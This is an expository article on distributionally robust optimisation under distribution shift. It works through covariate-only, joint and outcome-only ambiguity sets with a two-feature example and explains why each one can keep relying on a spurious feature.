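# Causal distributionally robust optimisation and spurious correlations

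## Distribution shift, worst-case training and spurious features

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a method for choosing a decision or a predictive model when the relevant probabilities are uncertain. The analyst specifies a set of probability distributions and picks the option with the best worst-case performance across them. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) credit the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when the vendor knows only the mean and variance of demand. Machine learning researchers also use DRO to guard against the risk that a model will face data unlike its training data.

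Spurious correlations are one source of that danger. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a neural network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training photographs stand in green pasture and most of the camels in brown desert, so background colour is an easy signal. Relying on it barely raises the training loss, but the network then does badly on a cow at the beach.

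Whether worst-case training helps here depends on the set of distributions from which an imagined adversary picks the worst one. The adversary might only be allowed to change how often each kind of photograph appears. The model faces a much harder test if the adversary may also change which animal goes with a given photograph, and if nothing stays fixed, there is nothing to learn. Is it enough for the set to allow changes in how outcomes depend on inputs, or must it also specify what stays the same?

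### Average loss and worst-case loss

Write X for the inputs, Y for the label, f for the model and ℓ for a loss function that scores predictions against labels. The usual way to train is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses f to minimise the average loss over the n training examples:

$$\min_f \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

This is sensible if future examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. DRO replaces the average with a worst case:

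$$\min_f \ \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big].$$

The set 𝒰 is the ambiguity set, and the adversary chooses the worst-case distribution from it in the inner maximisation. If 𝒰 contains only the empirical distribution of the training data, DRO is the same as ERM.

Most of the ambiguity sets below start from a ball, which is the set of all distributions Q within some radius of a reference distribution P, usually the empirical one. Defining a ball requires a measure of distance, and the two common families of distance measures behave quite differently.

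An f-divergence compares the probabilities that Q and P give to the same outcomes. It is the average of φ(dQ/dP) under P, where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the Pearson χ² divergence are both f-divergences, and Kuhn and colleagues explain that both are infinite if Q puts any mass where P has none. An adversary restricted to a ball defined by either divergence can therefore reweight the training examples but cannot add new ones.

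The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability mass has to travel. Picture P and Q as two piles of sand. A coupling, or transport plan, is an instruction for turning one pile into the other: it says how much sand goes from each origin to each destination. The distance is the cost of the cheapest plan,

$$W_p(P,Q) = \inf_{\gamma}\ \big(\mathbb{E}_\gamma[d(Z,\hat Z)^p]\big)^{1/p},$$

where γ ranges over couplings, Ẑ = (X̂, Ŷ) is the original data point, Z = (X, Y) is the moved one and d is a metric. Here the adversary can create inputs that nobody has observed, so long as they lie close to observed ones.

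### What can change between training and use

Any joint distribution of inputs and labels factors as P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X), and each factor can change. A covariate shift changes P(X) but not P(Y|X), so the mix of inputs changes while the best prediction for each input stays the same. A conditional shift, also called concept shift or Y|X shift, changes P(Y|X), so the best prediction for the same input may change.

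The two kinds of shift often occur together in real data. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied a large American online retailer that wanted to predict which new customers would not buy again within a year. The training customers had made their first purchase between January and September 2012. In October 2012 the firm, which had never offered more than 20% off, ran its first "buy one, get two free" promotion, and the model then had to score customers who had all arrived after that. A neural network's AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random lost customer above a random retained one) fell from 0.729 to 0.676, and a boosted-tree model's fell from 0.736 to 0.686. The mix of customers had visibly changed. The meaning of one feature had changed too, since large emailed discounts were associated with more churn before the promotion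 and less churn after it. That reversal was inferred by comparing feature attributions in two fitted models, which suggests a change in P(Y|X) but does not measure it, and the drop in AUROC combines the effects of both shifts.

The discount feature behaved like a spurious feature, though definitions vary a little. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, split the input into core features, whose distribution given the label is the same in training and test, and spurious features, whose distribution given the label differs. Kamath and colleagues instead look for a representation of the input such that the expected label given that representation is the same in every environment. If the overall frequency of each label is fixed, a core feature as Barsbey and colleagues define it also meets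 this condition. Under either definition, whether a feature is core depends on the range of distributions considered, so a feature that is core across ten hospitals can become spurious when an eleventh is added.

Where do spurious features come from? Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, describe several routes, with examples from text.

- **Confounding.** People who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothes, and book buyers may also hand out more "helpful" votes. Positive sentiment then predicts helpfulness even if it makes no review more helpful. Sell fewer books and the link weakens.
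- **Selection.** Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and that most romantic comedies reach this number but only excellent horror films do. Genre now predicts rating inside the dataset, and would predict it differently if the cut-off moved.
- **An effect of the label.** In a well-known collection of sentence pairs, annotators wrote text to fit a given label, and pairs whose second sentence contains a word like "not" are much more likely to carry the label "contradiction". Other writers might express contradiction in other ways.

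In each case the feature carries information about the label, so a predictor that minimises average loss will use it. When the correlation changes, P(Y|X) generally changes too. Veitch and colleagues showed the effect on a model's performance using Amazon reviews. They set the thresholds for "helpful" so that sentiment and label matched in 30% of training cases, then tested at other rates. Without correction, a fine-tuned language model did worse than chance when the two matched in 80% of test cases. Because they created the association themselves, the experiment shows what a model does with such a feature but doesn't measure how common such features are.

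The claim about P(Y|X) has an exception. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) includes a dataset of coloured digits in which the experimenters kept or discarded each image according to whether its colour matched its digit class. Both colour and class are visible in the image, so the selection depends only on the inputs. The correlation between colour and label varies across environments, but P(Y|X) stays the same, so the shift is purely a covariate shift. Something similar holds in the setting that Barsbey and colleagues study, where the core features determine the label perfectly but are harder to learn than the spurious ones. A model that had learned P(Y|X) exactly would be robust in both settings. If a network fails there, the cause is limited data or a training procedure that favours features that are easier to learn. The harder case is when the core feature is noisy, so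 that even the ideal predictor for the training distribution relies partly on the spurious one.

### An example with two features

A small example has this property and is simple enough to compute by hand. Let Y be +1 or −1 with equal odds. There are two features, each also +1 or −1:

- C, the core feature, equals Y with probability 0.8, always.
- S, the spurious feature, equals Y with probability 0.9 in training and 0.1 at test.

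The two features are independent given Y. Apart from the exact numbers, this is the "two-bit" model that Kamath and colleagues use to simplify Colored MNIST, a task that Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). In Colored MNIST, the label depends on a handwritten digit, and the digit's colour correlates with the label in training, but this correlation reverses at test.

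Which classifier is best in training? When C and S agree, predict their common value. When they disagree, somebody has to be wrong, and Bayes' rule says who. The probability that S is right is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.18}{0.26} \approx 0.692,$$

so the best choice is to side with S. The best training classifier therefore predicts S every time and ignores C. It is right 90% of the time, against 80% for a classifier that predicts C. At test the first scores 10% and the second still scores 80%.

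| Inputs | Share in training | Share at test | Chance that S is right, training | Chance that S is right, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and S agree | 74% | 26% | 0.973 | 0.308 |
| C and S disagree | 26% | 74% | 0.692 | 0.027 |

Both factors of the joint distribution, P(X) and P(Y|X), change between training and test. C and S disagree far more often at test, which is a covariate shift. With only that shift, the classifier that predicts S would still be right about 77% of the time. Its accuracy falls further, to 10%, because P(Y|X) also changes, as the last two columns show. When C and S disagree, the probability that S is right drops from 0.692 to 0.027 for the same inputs, which is a conditional shift.

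The log-odds of Y = +1 are 1.39 C + 2.20 S in training and 1.39 C − 2.20 S at test. The weight on C is ln 4 in both, while the weight on S changes from ln 9 to −ln 9.

No classifier scores above 80% on both the training and test distributions. In an equal mixture of the two, S matches Y half the time and carries no information about it, so no classifier beats predicting C, and a classifier that scores more than 80% on one distribution must score less on the other. Predicting C therefore solves the worst-case problem over these two distributions, although it is not the best classifier for either one. On the test distribution, for example, predicting the opposite of S scores 90%. An ambiguity set deals with the spurious feature if training against its worst case leads to predicting C.

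The KL divergence of the test distribution from the training distribution is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76, so a KL ball around the training distribution needs at least that radius to include the test distribution. Any transport plan between the two has to change S or Y for at least 80% of the population. These distances do not shrink with more data. In another common use of DRO, the ball guards against sampling error and, as Kuhn and colleagues describe, its radius can decay to zero as observations accumulate.

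Accuracy can also hide reliance on S. With the original Colored MNIST numbers, the digit is misleading 25% of the time and the colour 10% or 20%. Kamath and colleagues find that ERM then follows the colour and is wrong 90% of the time after the flip. When they make the digit the stronger signal, misleading only 10% of the time against 20% or 25% for the colour, ERM makes the same yes-or-no predictions as a model that uses the digit alone. But its squared loss after the flip is 0.28, against 0.18 for the digit-only model, because its confidence still depends on the colour.

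### Two meanings of "causal"

Several of the proposals for choosing an ambiguity set carry the word "causal", and the word covers two separate ideas.

One is a restriction on what the adversary knows when moving the inputs. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making with Side Information*, consider demand at vending machines, which depends on location, weather and the state of the economy. Uncertainty about those features can create uncertainty about demand, they argue, but not the reverse, so a perturbation of the features should not depend on demand. In the notation used above, the new input X must be independent of the old outcome Ŷ once we know the old input X̂:

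$$X \perp \hat{Y} \mid \hat{X}.$$

A transport plan that obeys this condition is a causal coupling. Outcomes may still move, and how they move may depend on any of the variables. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure*, use the same condition and call it "causal information structure". In the two-feature example, flipping S for the whole population obeys the condition, but flipping S only where it matches Y breaks it because that plan uses the label. The condition has a causal motivation, but it only requires conditional independence in a transport plan. It treats C and S alike, as two coordinates of X, and does not assume that either causes Y or has a stable link to Y.

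The other idea is the structural causal model, a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its causes and a noise term. In *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) build their ambiguity set by keeping the structural equations fixed and letting the noise vary. They also rank earlier constraints on transport by how much causal information each preserves, from none, to the order of the variables, to the causal graph, to the equations themselves. The two ideas overlap at the second level, because for two variables in the order X, then Y, preserving the order is exactly the condition of Yang and colleagues. Constraints that preserve the graph or the equations require knowledge that a causal coupling does not.

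For the two-feature example, one such model is Y := a fair coin, C := Y·N₁ and S := Y·N₂, where the noise terms N₁ and N₂ are independent and equal +1 with probability 0.8 and 0.9 respectively. If the adversary can change only the distribution of N₂, it can produce the shift from training to test but leaves C's link to the label intact, as an intervention on the mechanism behind S would. Allowing it to change the distribution of N₁ too keeps the equations the same but no longer protects C's link to the label, so someone must still choose which noise distributions the adversary may change.

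## When the adversary may change only the inputs

The simplest approach is to hold P(Y|X) fixed, so that the adversary can change how common each input is but not how likely each label is for a given input. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) developed this covariate-only DRO in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, under the name "marginal DRO". They were concerned that a model can have a low average loss and still do badly on a minority group, which developers often can't check because nobody recorded who belongs to it. Lenders in the United States, for example, generally may not ask applicants about race. Duchi and colleagues therefore looked for a model that does well on every subpopulation above a certain size, without knowing in advance which ones matter.

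### The worst-off share of inputs

The adversary may choose any input distribution Q₀ that could describe at least a fraction α of the population, where α is fixed in advance. This means that P(X) is a mixture of Q₀, with weight at least α, and some remainder. Q₀ can therefore make an input at most 1/α times as common as it was, or five times when α is 0.2. Labels still follow the original P(Y|X).

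This adversary cares about the conditional risk, which is the average loss on a given input over the randomness in its label:

$$r_f(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\mid X=x\big].$$

The best attack is to rank the inputs by r_f and keep the worst α of them. The worst-case loss is therefore the average of r_f over that tail, a quantity that finance calls conditional value at risk. Duchi and colleagues write it in a dual form,

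$$\sup_{Q_0}\ \mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q_0}[r_f(X)] \;=\; \inf_{\eta}\ \Big\{\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[(r_f(X)-\eta)_+\big]+\eta\Big\},$$

where (t)₊ is t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. At the optimum, η is the cut-off above which an input counts as part of the tail. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, the contest with the adversary turns into a single convex minimisation over those parameters and η.

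The ranking uses the average loss at each input rather than the loss each individual example happened to incur. The paper illustrates the difference with a toy problem, fitting a line through the origin with absolute error as the loss. Most of the points (85%) lie to the right of zero, where Y equals X plus a lot of noise. The other 15% lie to the left, where Y equals −X exactly. A slope of 1 suits the majority, but its average loss is 1 on the left and 0.80 on the right. Joint DRO, whose adversary may reweight inputs and labels together, puts most of its weight on right-hand points whose noise happened to be large, which no line could have fitted. Averaging out the noise first reveals the left-hand group's higher average loss, and in this problem only covariate-only DRO produced a line that worked for both sides.

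### Estimating an average from one observation

In practice, analysts can rarely observe r_f(x). An analyst who can collect several labels for the same input, for instance by asking several annotators, can estimate it by averaging the losses. With n inputs and m labels for each, Duchi and colleagues bound the error in the worst-case loss of a fixed model by a term of order n^(−1/2) + m^(−1/2). But a defendant or a patient has only one outcome. Using that single observed loss in place of the average turns the method back into joint DRO, which gives extra weight to examples whose losses are high by chance.

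Their way round this begins with an identity:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_f(X)-\eta)_+\big] \;=\; \sup_{h:\,\mathcal{X}\to[0,1]} \mathbb{E}\big[h(X)\,(\ell(f(X),Y)-\eta)\big].$$

The function h gives each input a weight between 0 and 1. The right-hand side contains no conditional average, so for any given h, one label per input is enough to estimate the expectation. But h can now vary too freely. If all the inputs in a sample are distinct, h can equal 1 on exactly the examples whose loss exceeds η, which gives joint DRO again.

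So h needs a constraint. Duchi and colleagues assume that similar inputs have similar conditional risk, with |r_f(x) − r_f(x′)| at most L times the distance between x and x′. Under this assumption, the adversary loses little by using weights that vary smoothly across inputs. They also replace the average excess over η with its Lᵖ norm, for some p above 1 and at most 2, which gives an upper bound on the original worst case. In the resulting objective, the optimiser may move some of one example's loss onto another, with a penalty that grows with the distance between them, and only the loss still above η counts. An isolated high loss can be spread over its low-loss neighbours with little penalty, but losses in a cluster of high losses must move farther to reach low-loss examples, which incurs a larger penalty.

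The method reduces to ERM when the constant L is 0 and becomes joint DRO as L grows without limit. In practice the analyst tunes L on held-out data.

The theoretical drawback is slow convergence. With d input dimensions, the proven bound on the error shrinks like n^(−(p−1)/(d+1)). For p = 2 and ten dimensions that is n^(−1/11), so halving the error could take about 2,000 times as much data. Duchi and colleagues suspect this is too pessimistic, partly because their estimate becomes a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss at the much faster rate of n^(−1/4).

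### What the experiments found

The simulations support this suspicion. On a version of the toy problem with extra irrelevant inputs, covariate-only DRO did clearly better than ERM and joint DRO on the worst 5% of inputs. It did so with as few as 500 samples in up to ten dimensions, but needed more than 1,000 to do so in fifty dimensions.

In the cleanest test on real data, 13 people had rated the similarity of each pair of words from 0 to 10, which was enough ratings to estimate the average directly. All the methods had low average error, but ERM was close to random on the hardest 5% of pairs. Joint DRO cut the error on those pairs by nearly half, and covariate-only DRO cut it further.

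Results for predicting criminal reoffending were more modest. Duchi and colleagues split the population in seven ways, by race, age, sex and so on, and measured the error on the worse-off side of each split. Relative to ERM, covariate-only DRO at its better setting changed that error by between −2.6 and +0.4 percentage points, while joint DRO raised it by between 1 and 11 points. The largest gain in their table is in one of the race columns, although they write that it came from the split between young and old, where the table shows a gain of at most 1.1 points.

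In the last test, they trained on red wines and predicted quality ratings for white ones. Covariate-only DRO beat both alternatives, even though white wines are not a subpopulation of red wines and their chemistry may relate to quality differently. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one dataset and the theory doesn't guarantee it. None of these experiments included a feature whose link to the label was known to reverse, so they show that the method can help hard or neglected groups, but not whether it removes a spurious feature.

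### Why the spurious feature survives

In general it doesn't remove one, and the proof is short. For each input x, let f*(x) be the prediction with the lowest conditional risk. Then for any other model f and every x,

$$r_{f^*}(x) \le r_f(x).$$

Averaging over an input distribution Q preserves the inequality, so f* has the lowest expected loss under Q, whatever Q is. Taking the worst Q in a set 𝒬 preserves it too:

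$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_Q[r_{f^*}(X)] \;\le\; \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_Q[r_f(X)].$$

So if the model class contains f*, then f* solves the covariate-only problem for any size or shape of 𝒬, because changing how common an input is does not change the best prediction for it. But ERM also finds f* given unlimited data, so if the best predictor for the training distribution uses a spurious feature, the robust solution uses it too.

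Other models can sometimes tie with f*, because an adversary who looks only at the worst inputs ignores small mistakes elsewhere. Ties don't help in the two-feature example, though. Compare the S-follower, which always predicts the spurious feature S, with the C-follower, which always predicts the core feature C. They differ only on the 26% of inputs where C and S disagree, and there the S-follower is wrong 30.8% of the time and the C-follower 69.2% of the time. Where the features agree, both are wrong 2.7% of the time. Every attack therefore concentrates on the disagreements, which is where S looks best:

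| Smallest share α | Worst-case error, S-follower | Worst-case error, C-follower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as ERM) | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.5 | 17.3% | 37.3% |
| 0.35 | 23.6% | 52.1% |
| 0.26 or less | 30.8% | 69.2% |

As the adversary gets stronger, the advantage of following the spurious feature S grows from 10 percentage points under ERM to more than 38. At every α, the optimal classifier follows S when the two features disagree.

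In the row for α = 0.35, the adversary can make inputs up to 2.86 times as common. C and S disagree 2.85 times as often at test as in training, so the ambiguity set contains the exact test distribution of inputs. Covariate-only DRO then guarantees the S-follower an accuracy of at least 76%, but only if P(Y|X) does not change. The actual reversal changes P(Y|X), so the guarantee does not apply to it.

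This adversary is easy to confuse with one who moves inputs but lets each example keep its old label. Duchi and colleagues mention Wasserstein balls of this second kind, in which changing a label has infinite cost. The second adversary can still change P(Y|X), so the proof above doesn't apply to it. In the two-feature example, flipping S for everyone while keeping the labels produces the test distribution exactly.

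### When changing the inputs does matter

The proof assumes that the model class contains f* and that there is enough data to find it. If either assumption fails, the mix of inputs can affect what the model learns.

When the model class is restricted, the fit can depend on how the inputs are weighted. No single line fits both sides of the toy regression problem, so the best compromise depends on the weight given to each side. Under suitable conditions, reweighting inputs can lead a restricted model to a causal predictor, but restricting the model class doesn't guarantee this. If the S-follower and the C-follower are the only models available in the two-feature example, training against this adversary still selects the S-follower.

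Covariate-only DRO favours whichever feature is more reliable in training when the two conflict, so it helps when that is the core feature. Suppose C always matches the label and S still matches it 90% of the time. A classifier that follows S is then wrong on every input where the two disagree, while one that follows C is never wrong. If C is harder to learn, as in the tasks that Barsbey and colleagues study, a network trained by ERM may still rely on S and have a 10% error rate, but an adversary who can concentrate on the disagreements raises that rate to 100%. Barsbey and colleagues point out that a learner can avoid the spurious feature by exploiting training examples in which it conflicts with the label, and covariate-only DRO can give those examples more weight.

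That presupposes that some conflicting examples exist. In *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) study what happens when there are none. They compare the training data with an ideal distribution in which every combination of label and spurious attribute is equally common, and they assume that P(Y|X) is the same in both. For each distribution they consider the minimal sufficient statistic, the most compressed summary of X that keeps all its information about Y. If the training data cover every input that the ideal distribution covers, a summary that is minimal and sufficient in training is also minimal and sufficient under the ideal distribution, so a bias in the inputs does no harm. If some inputs never occur in training, the training summary can contain spurious features or leave out core ones. For example, if every cow in the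 training data stands on grass, the data can't show whether the label depends on the cow or the grass.

They tested this with an artificial task whose answer, a digit from 0 to 9, came from arithmetic on numbers in a sequence of characters. In one version, every training sequence contained a marked chunk whose value equalled the answer. A small recurrent network scored 100% on new sequences with the marker and 10.3% on those without it, about the same as guessing. In another version, the last chunk always had a positive value in training, and accuracy fell from 99.9% to 14.7% on sequences that broke this pattern. The rule for the answer never changed, so changing the inputs was enough to cause the failure.

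The form of covariate-only DRO that Duchi and colleagues propose could not have prevented this, since multiplying a probability of zero by 1/α still gives zero. Zhou and colleagues' result also requires P(Y|X) to be the same in the training and ideal distributions, which fails if the core feature is noisy. In the two-feature example, S is right 69% of the time when the features disagree, and making S independent of the label lowers this to 20%.

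Sparse data cause a milder version of the same problem. Wang, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Contextual Optimization under Covariate Shift*, consider a decision-maker who meets a new input far from most of the historical ones. Methods that average over nearby examples become unstable there, while a parametric model such as a linear regression extrapolates steadily but may have the wrong form. They build one Wasserstein ball around each kind of estimate of P(Y|X) and let the adversary choose only distributions that lie in both balls. The adversary can vary the distribution of outcomes only because the analyst is unsure what it is. Wang and colleagues still assume that the true P(Y|X) is the same in the historical and new data.

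### Where a fixed P(Y|X) is a good assumption

Duchi and colleagues think the assumption suits tasks in which people label the input by looking at it, as annotators do with photographs. Making one kind of photograph more common doesn't change what those photographs show. An analyst can also let the adversary shift only some variables, such as the country where a photograph was taken, while holding fixed the distribution of everything else given those variables.

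Medical records often violate the assumption that P(Y|X) stays fixed. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) describes a model that predicts disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the result. An order is evidence of disease because doctors tend to test people who seem ill. If the hospital begins testing more healthy patients, an order becomes weaker evidence, so P(Y|X) changes. Covariate-only DRO does not protect against this change.

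Duchi and colleagues offer a partial remedy for hidden variables such as income or location. The analyst sets a bound δ on how far such a variable can move the average loss at a given input, and the method protects against changes up to that bound. The method is covariate-only DRO at δ = 0 and approaches joint DRO as δ grows. Covering the reversal in the two-feature example would require a δ of at least 0.67 on a loss that runs from 0 to 1, which leaves little structure for the method to use.

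If P(Y|X) is stable, however, ignoring that leads to worse decisions. *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (Cai, Jiang and Li, 2024) shows this with a small decision problem. A decision-maker sees z, chooses a number u between −1 and 1, and incurs a loss of c·u, where c equals z plus noise. The aim is to minimise a high percentile of the loss, such as the 80th. If z is well above zero, c is probably positive and u = −1 is the right choice. If z is close to zero, the sign of c is uncertain and u = 0 is the safe option.

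Let z and the noise both have variance 1. With z centred on zero, the safe option wins 60% of the time. Now move the average of z up to s and leave the distribution of c given z alone. A decision-maker who knows that only z has shifted chooses u = 0 with probability

$$\Phi(0.84-s)-\Phi(-0.84-s),$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and 0.84 is its 80th percentile. For s = 2 that is 12%. The alternative is to guard against every joint distribution whose pair of averages lies within some distance R of the original pair. To include the true shift, R has to be √2·s, and a ball that large also contains distributions in which the average of c moves and that of z doesn't. A positive z then says much less about the sign of c. Cai and colleagues' formula for this case is

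$$\Phi(0.84+R-s)-\Phi(-0.84-R-s),$$

which gives 95% for s = 2. (Maximising over the whole ball gives more than 99%, because the averages of c and z can move in opposite directions.) As s grows, the first probability falls towards zero and the second rises towards one, so a larger shift makes one decision-maker more decisive and leaves the other doing nothing.

Using the structure requires some information about the new inputs. Cai and colleagues use unlabelled test data to estimate how much more or less common each input has become, then reweight the training examples to match. In a simulation with four covariates, prediction intervals designed to contain the true value 80% of the time did so only 55% of the time after a shift, but 81% of the time with reweighting. Covariate-only DRO is the more cautious option for someone who has no test inputs yet but still trusts that P(Y|X) will stay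 the same. Both methods depend on that assumption. If the relation between z and c had reversed, the decision-maker who confidently chose u = −1 would have been wrong most of the time.

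## When the adversary may change outcomes without restriction

Covariate-only DRO fails on the two-feature example because the reversal of S changes P(Y|X), which the adversary in that method cannot change. Joint DRO removes this restriction by letting the adversary choose any joint distribution of inputs and labels within a given f-divergence of the training distribution. The adversary can then change both how common an input is and how common each label is for that input. The analyst no longer has to guess which relationships might change, but also doesn't specify any that will stay the same.

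### Reweighting inputs and labels together

Joint DRO is easiest to analyse in its tail-average form. As in covariate-only DRO, the adversary keeps the worst share α and can make nothing more than 1/α times as common, but it now ranks individual examples by their own losses instead of ranking inputs by their average loss:

$$\sup_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(f(X),Y)] \;=\; \inf_{\eta}\ \Big\{\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[(\ell(f(X),Y)-\eta)_+\big]+\eta\Big\}.$$

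This worst case depends only on the distribution of training losses, so joint DRO amounts to risk aversion about those losses. More generally, Kuhn and colleagues explain that any "coherent" risk measure (a way of scoring uncertain losses that satisfies certain axioms) equals a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions, given one further technical condition.

What does this risk aversion do to a classifier? Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that under 0-1 loss, which counts mistakes, it changes almost nothing. Every example then has a loss of either 0 or 1, so the adversary's best attack gives one weight to all the mistakes and another to all the correct predictions. The worst-case error therefore depends only on the training error, and it rises with the training error until it reaches 100%. In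 the tail-average form,

$$\text{worst-case error} = \min\Big(1,\ \frac{\text{training error}}{\alpha}\Big).$$

If some model has a worst-case error below 100%, joint DRO and ERM yield the same classifiers. This holds for any model class, and for finite samples as well as the full distribution.

In the two-feature example, the S-follower has a training error of 10% and the C-follower 20%. Their worst-case errors are 20% and 40% at α = 0.5, and 50% and 100% at α = 0.2. At α = 0.1 and below, both are 100%, so joint DRO ranks the two equally. It does not rank the C-follower higher at any value of α.

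This happens even when the ambiguity set includes the reversal. S is wrong nine times as often at test as in training, so the set contains the test distribution once α falls to 1/9. At that point the S-follower's worst-case error is 90%, the same as its error at test. But the set also contains distributions in which C is always wrong, so the C-follower's worst-case error is 100%, even though its error at test is 20%. A KL ball just large enough to contain the test distribution gives the same two worst-case errors.

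### Training with a smoother loss

Practitioners rarely train classifiers on 0-1 loss because it is hard to optimise. They use a smoother substitute, such as the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues have two results for training with a substitute loss.

Joint DRO has a solution that predicts the same class as the best classifier for the training distribution if data are unlimited, the model class is unrestricted, φ in the f-divergence is differentiable, and the loss belongs to a family that includes the logistic, hinge and cross-entropy losses. Under these assumptions, every solution does so on the inputs that the worst-case distribution covers.

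The other result applies to finite data and restricted models with a single real-valued output. Any stationary point of joint DRO is also a stationary point of ERM with a "steeper" loss, whose slope equals the original slope times a factor that never decreases as the loss rises. The exponential loss, for example, is steeper than the logistic loss and more sensitive to outliers. Hu and colleagues conclude that joint DRO still tries to find the best classifier for the training distribution, but is more sensitive to outliers. In a restricted class, though, different losses can produce different classifiers, so this result alone doesn't show that joint DRO and ERM will produce the same one.

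In the experiments, the two methods did differ, and joint DRO mostly performed worse. With linear models and a KL radius of 0.5, joint DRO had a higher ordinary error than ERM on all eight datasets in the main comparison.

Hu and colleagues blame the adversary's freedom to weight every example separately. Their remedy is for the analyst to sort the training examples into categories z and to assume that only the frequencies of the categories change:

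$$q(x,y\mid z)=p(x,y\mid z),\qquad q(z)\neq p(z).$$

For the Pearson χ² divergence and a small enough radius δ, the worst-case loss is the average loss plus √δ times the standard deviation of the loss across categories. The second term penalises a model for doing much worse on some categories than on others.

With class labels as the categories, this structured version had a lower error under the worst mix of classes than joint DRO on all eight datasets and than ERM on seven. On a letter-recognition dataset, the worst-mix error was 36.6% for ERM, 34.7% for joint DRO and 22.5% for the structured version. The structured version's ordinary error was higher than ERM's, at 19.3% against 14.3%. Hu and colleagues expected a gain because they tested against the same kind of shift they had trained for.

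The choice of categories determines what the method protects against. Grouping by label would do nothing in the two-feature example, because the S-follower has the same 10% error in both classes. Group DRO, covered in a later section, usually groups examples by the spurious attribute as well as the label.

### Changing only the outcomes

Joint DRO lets the adversary use part of its budget to change the inputs. An alternative is to reserve the whole budget for changes to P(Y|X). In *Learning from a Biased Sample*, Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022) built an ambiguity set of this kind for data with selection bias. One of their examples concerns online surveys that overestimated vaccine uptake. People without a college degree were under-represented, which an analyst can correct because the surveys recorded education. People who distrust health authorities may also have been under-represented, but the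 surveys did not record distrust, so an analyst cannot correct for it in the same way.

Let A = 1 if a person enters the sample. Sahoo and colleagues allow the chance of entering to depend on X almost arbitrarily, but they limit how much it can depend on the outcome once X is known:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\ \le\ \frac{P(A=1\mid X=x,\,Y=y)}{P(A=1\mid X=x)}\ \le\ \Gamma .$$

This amounts to a bound on the likelihood ratio between the target and training distributions of the outcome:

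$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\ \le\ \frac{q(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}\ \le\ \Gamma .$$

When outcomes are continuous, the worst-case adversary ranks the possible outcomes at each input by loss, multiplies the probability of the worst 1/(Γ+1) of them by Γ, and divides the probability of the rest by Γ. For Γ = 2, the worst third of outcomes become twice as likely and the other two thirds half as likely.

Sahoo and colleagues turn this contest into ordinary loss minimisation with a second function a(x), which learns the cut-off between the two groups of outcomes:

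$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\ell + \Big(1-\frac{1}{\Gamma}\Big)a(x) + \Big(\Gamma-\frac{1}{\Gamma}\Big)\big(\ell-a(x)\big)_+ .$$

If ℓ is convex in the prediction, this new loss is jointly convex in the prediction and the cut-off. Minimising its training average over f and a gives the best worst-case prediction at every input. The same f is therefore optimal for any target distribution of inputs that the training inputs cover, given a mild boundedness condition. The result does not extend to kinds of input that never occur in training. In practice, f and a are two neural networks trained side by side. Joint DRO with a similar bound needs only a single number in place of a(x).

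They compared the two versions on hospital records, using 20 patient attributes to predict length of stay in intensive care. They had resampled the training data so that some lengths of stay were over-represented. As Γ rose, the conditional version became less accurate on the biased data but more accurate on the original population, while the joint version's results changed much less.

They also trained on about 404,000 responses to an online health survey with a response rate of 2 to 10%, then tested on a telephone survey with a response rate of 44%. The outcome was a score for anxiety and depression, which they had to impute for the telephone survey from a related question. Again the conditional version did better than the joint one on the target. Raising Γ improved performance up to a point and then worsened it, and an analyst without target outcomes can't locate that point.

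### Why the spurious feature can survive

These experiments concern biased samples, and none includes a feature known to reverse. In the two-feature example, following S is still the better robust choice when the adversary has this extra freedom. Where C and S disagree, an adversary with Γ = 2 can raise the S-follower's error from 30.8% to 61.5% and the C-follower's from 69.2% to 84.6%. The adversary's set includes the test version of P(Y|X) only once Γ reaches about 25.6, and the S-follower's error is still lower there, at 97.3% compared with 98.8%.

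The general reason is symmetry. Suppose the label +1 has probability p > 1/2 at some input, and the adversary may move this probability by up to ε in either direction. Then the worst-case errors are

$$\text{predict } {+1}:\ 1-p+\varepsilon, \qquad \text{predict } {-1}:\ p+\varepsilon .$$

Both errors rise by the same amount, so the class that was better in training is still better. If ε is large enough for both errors to reach 100%, the two classes tie.

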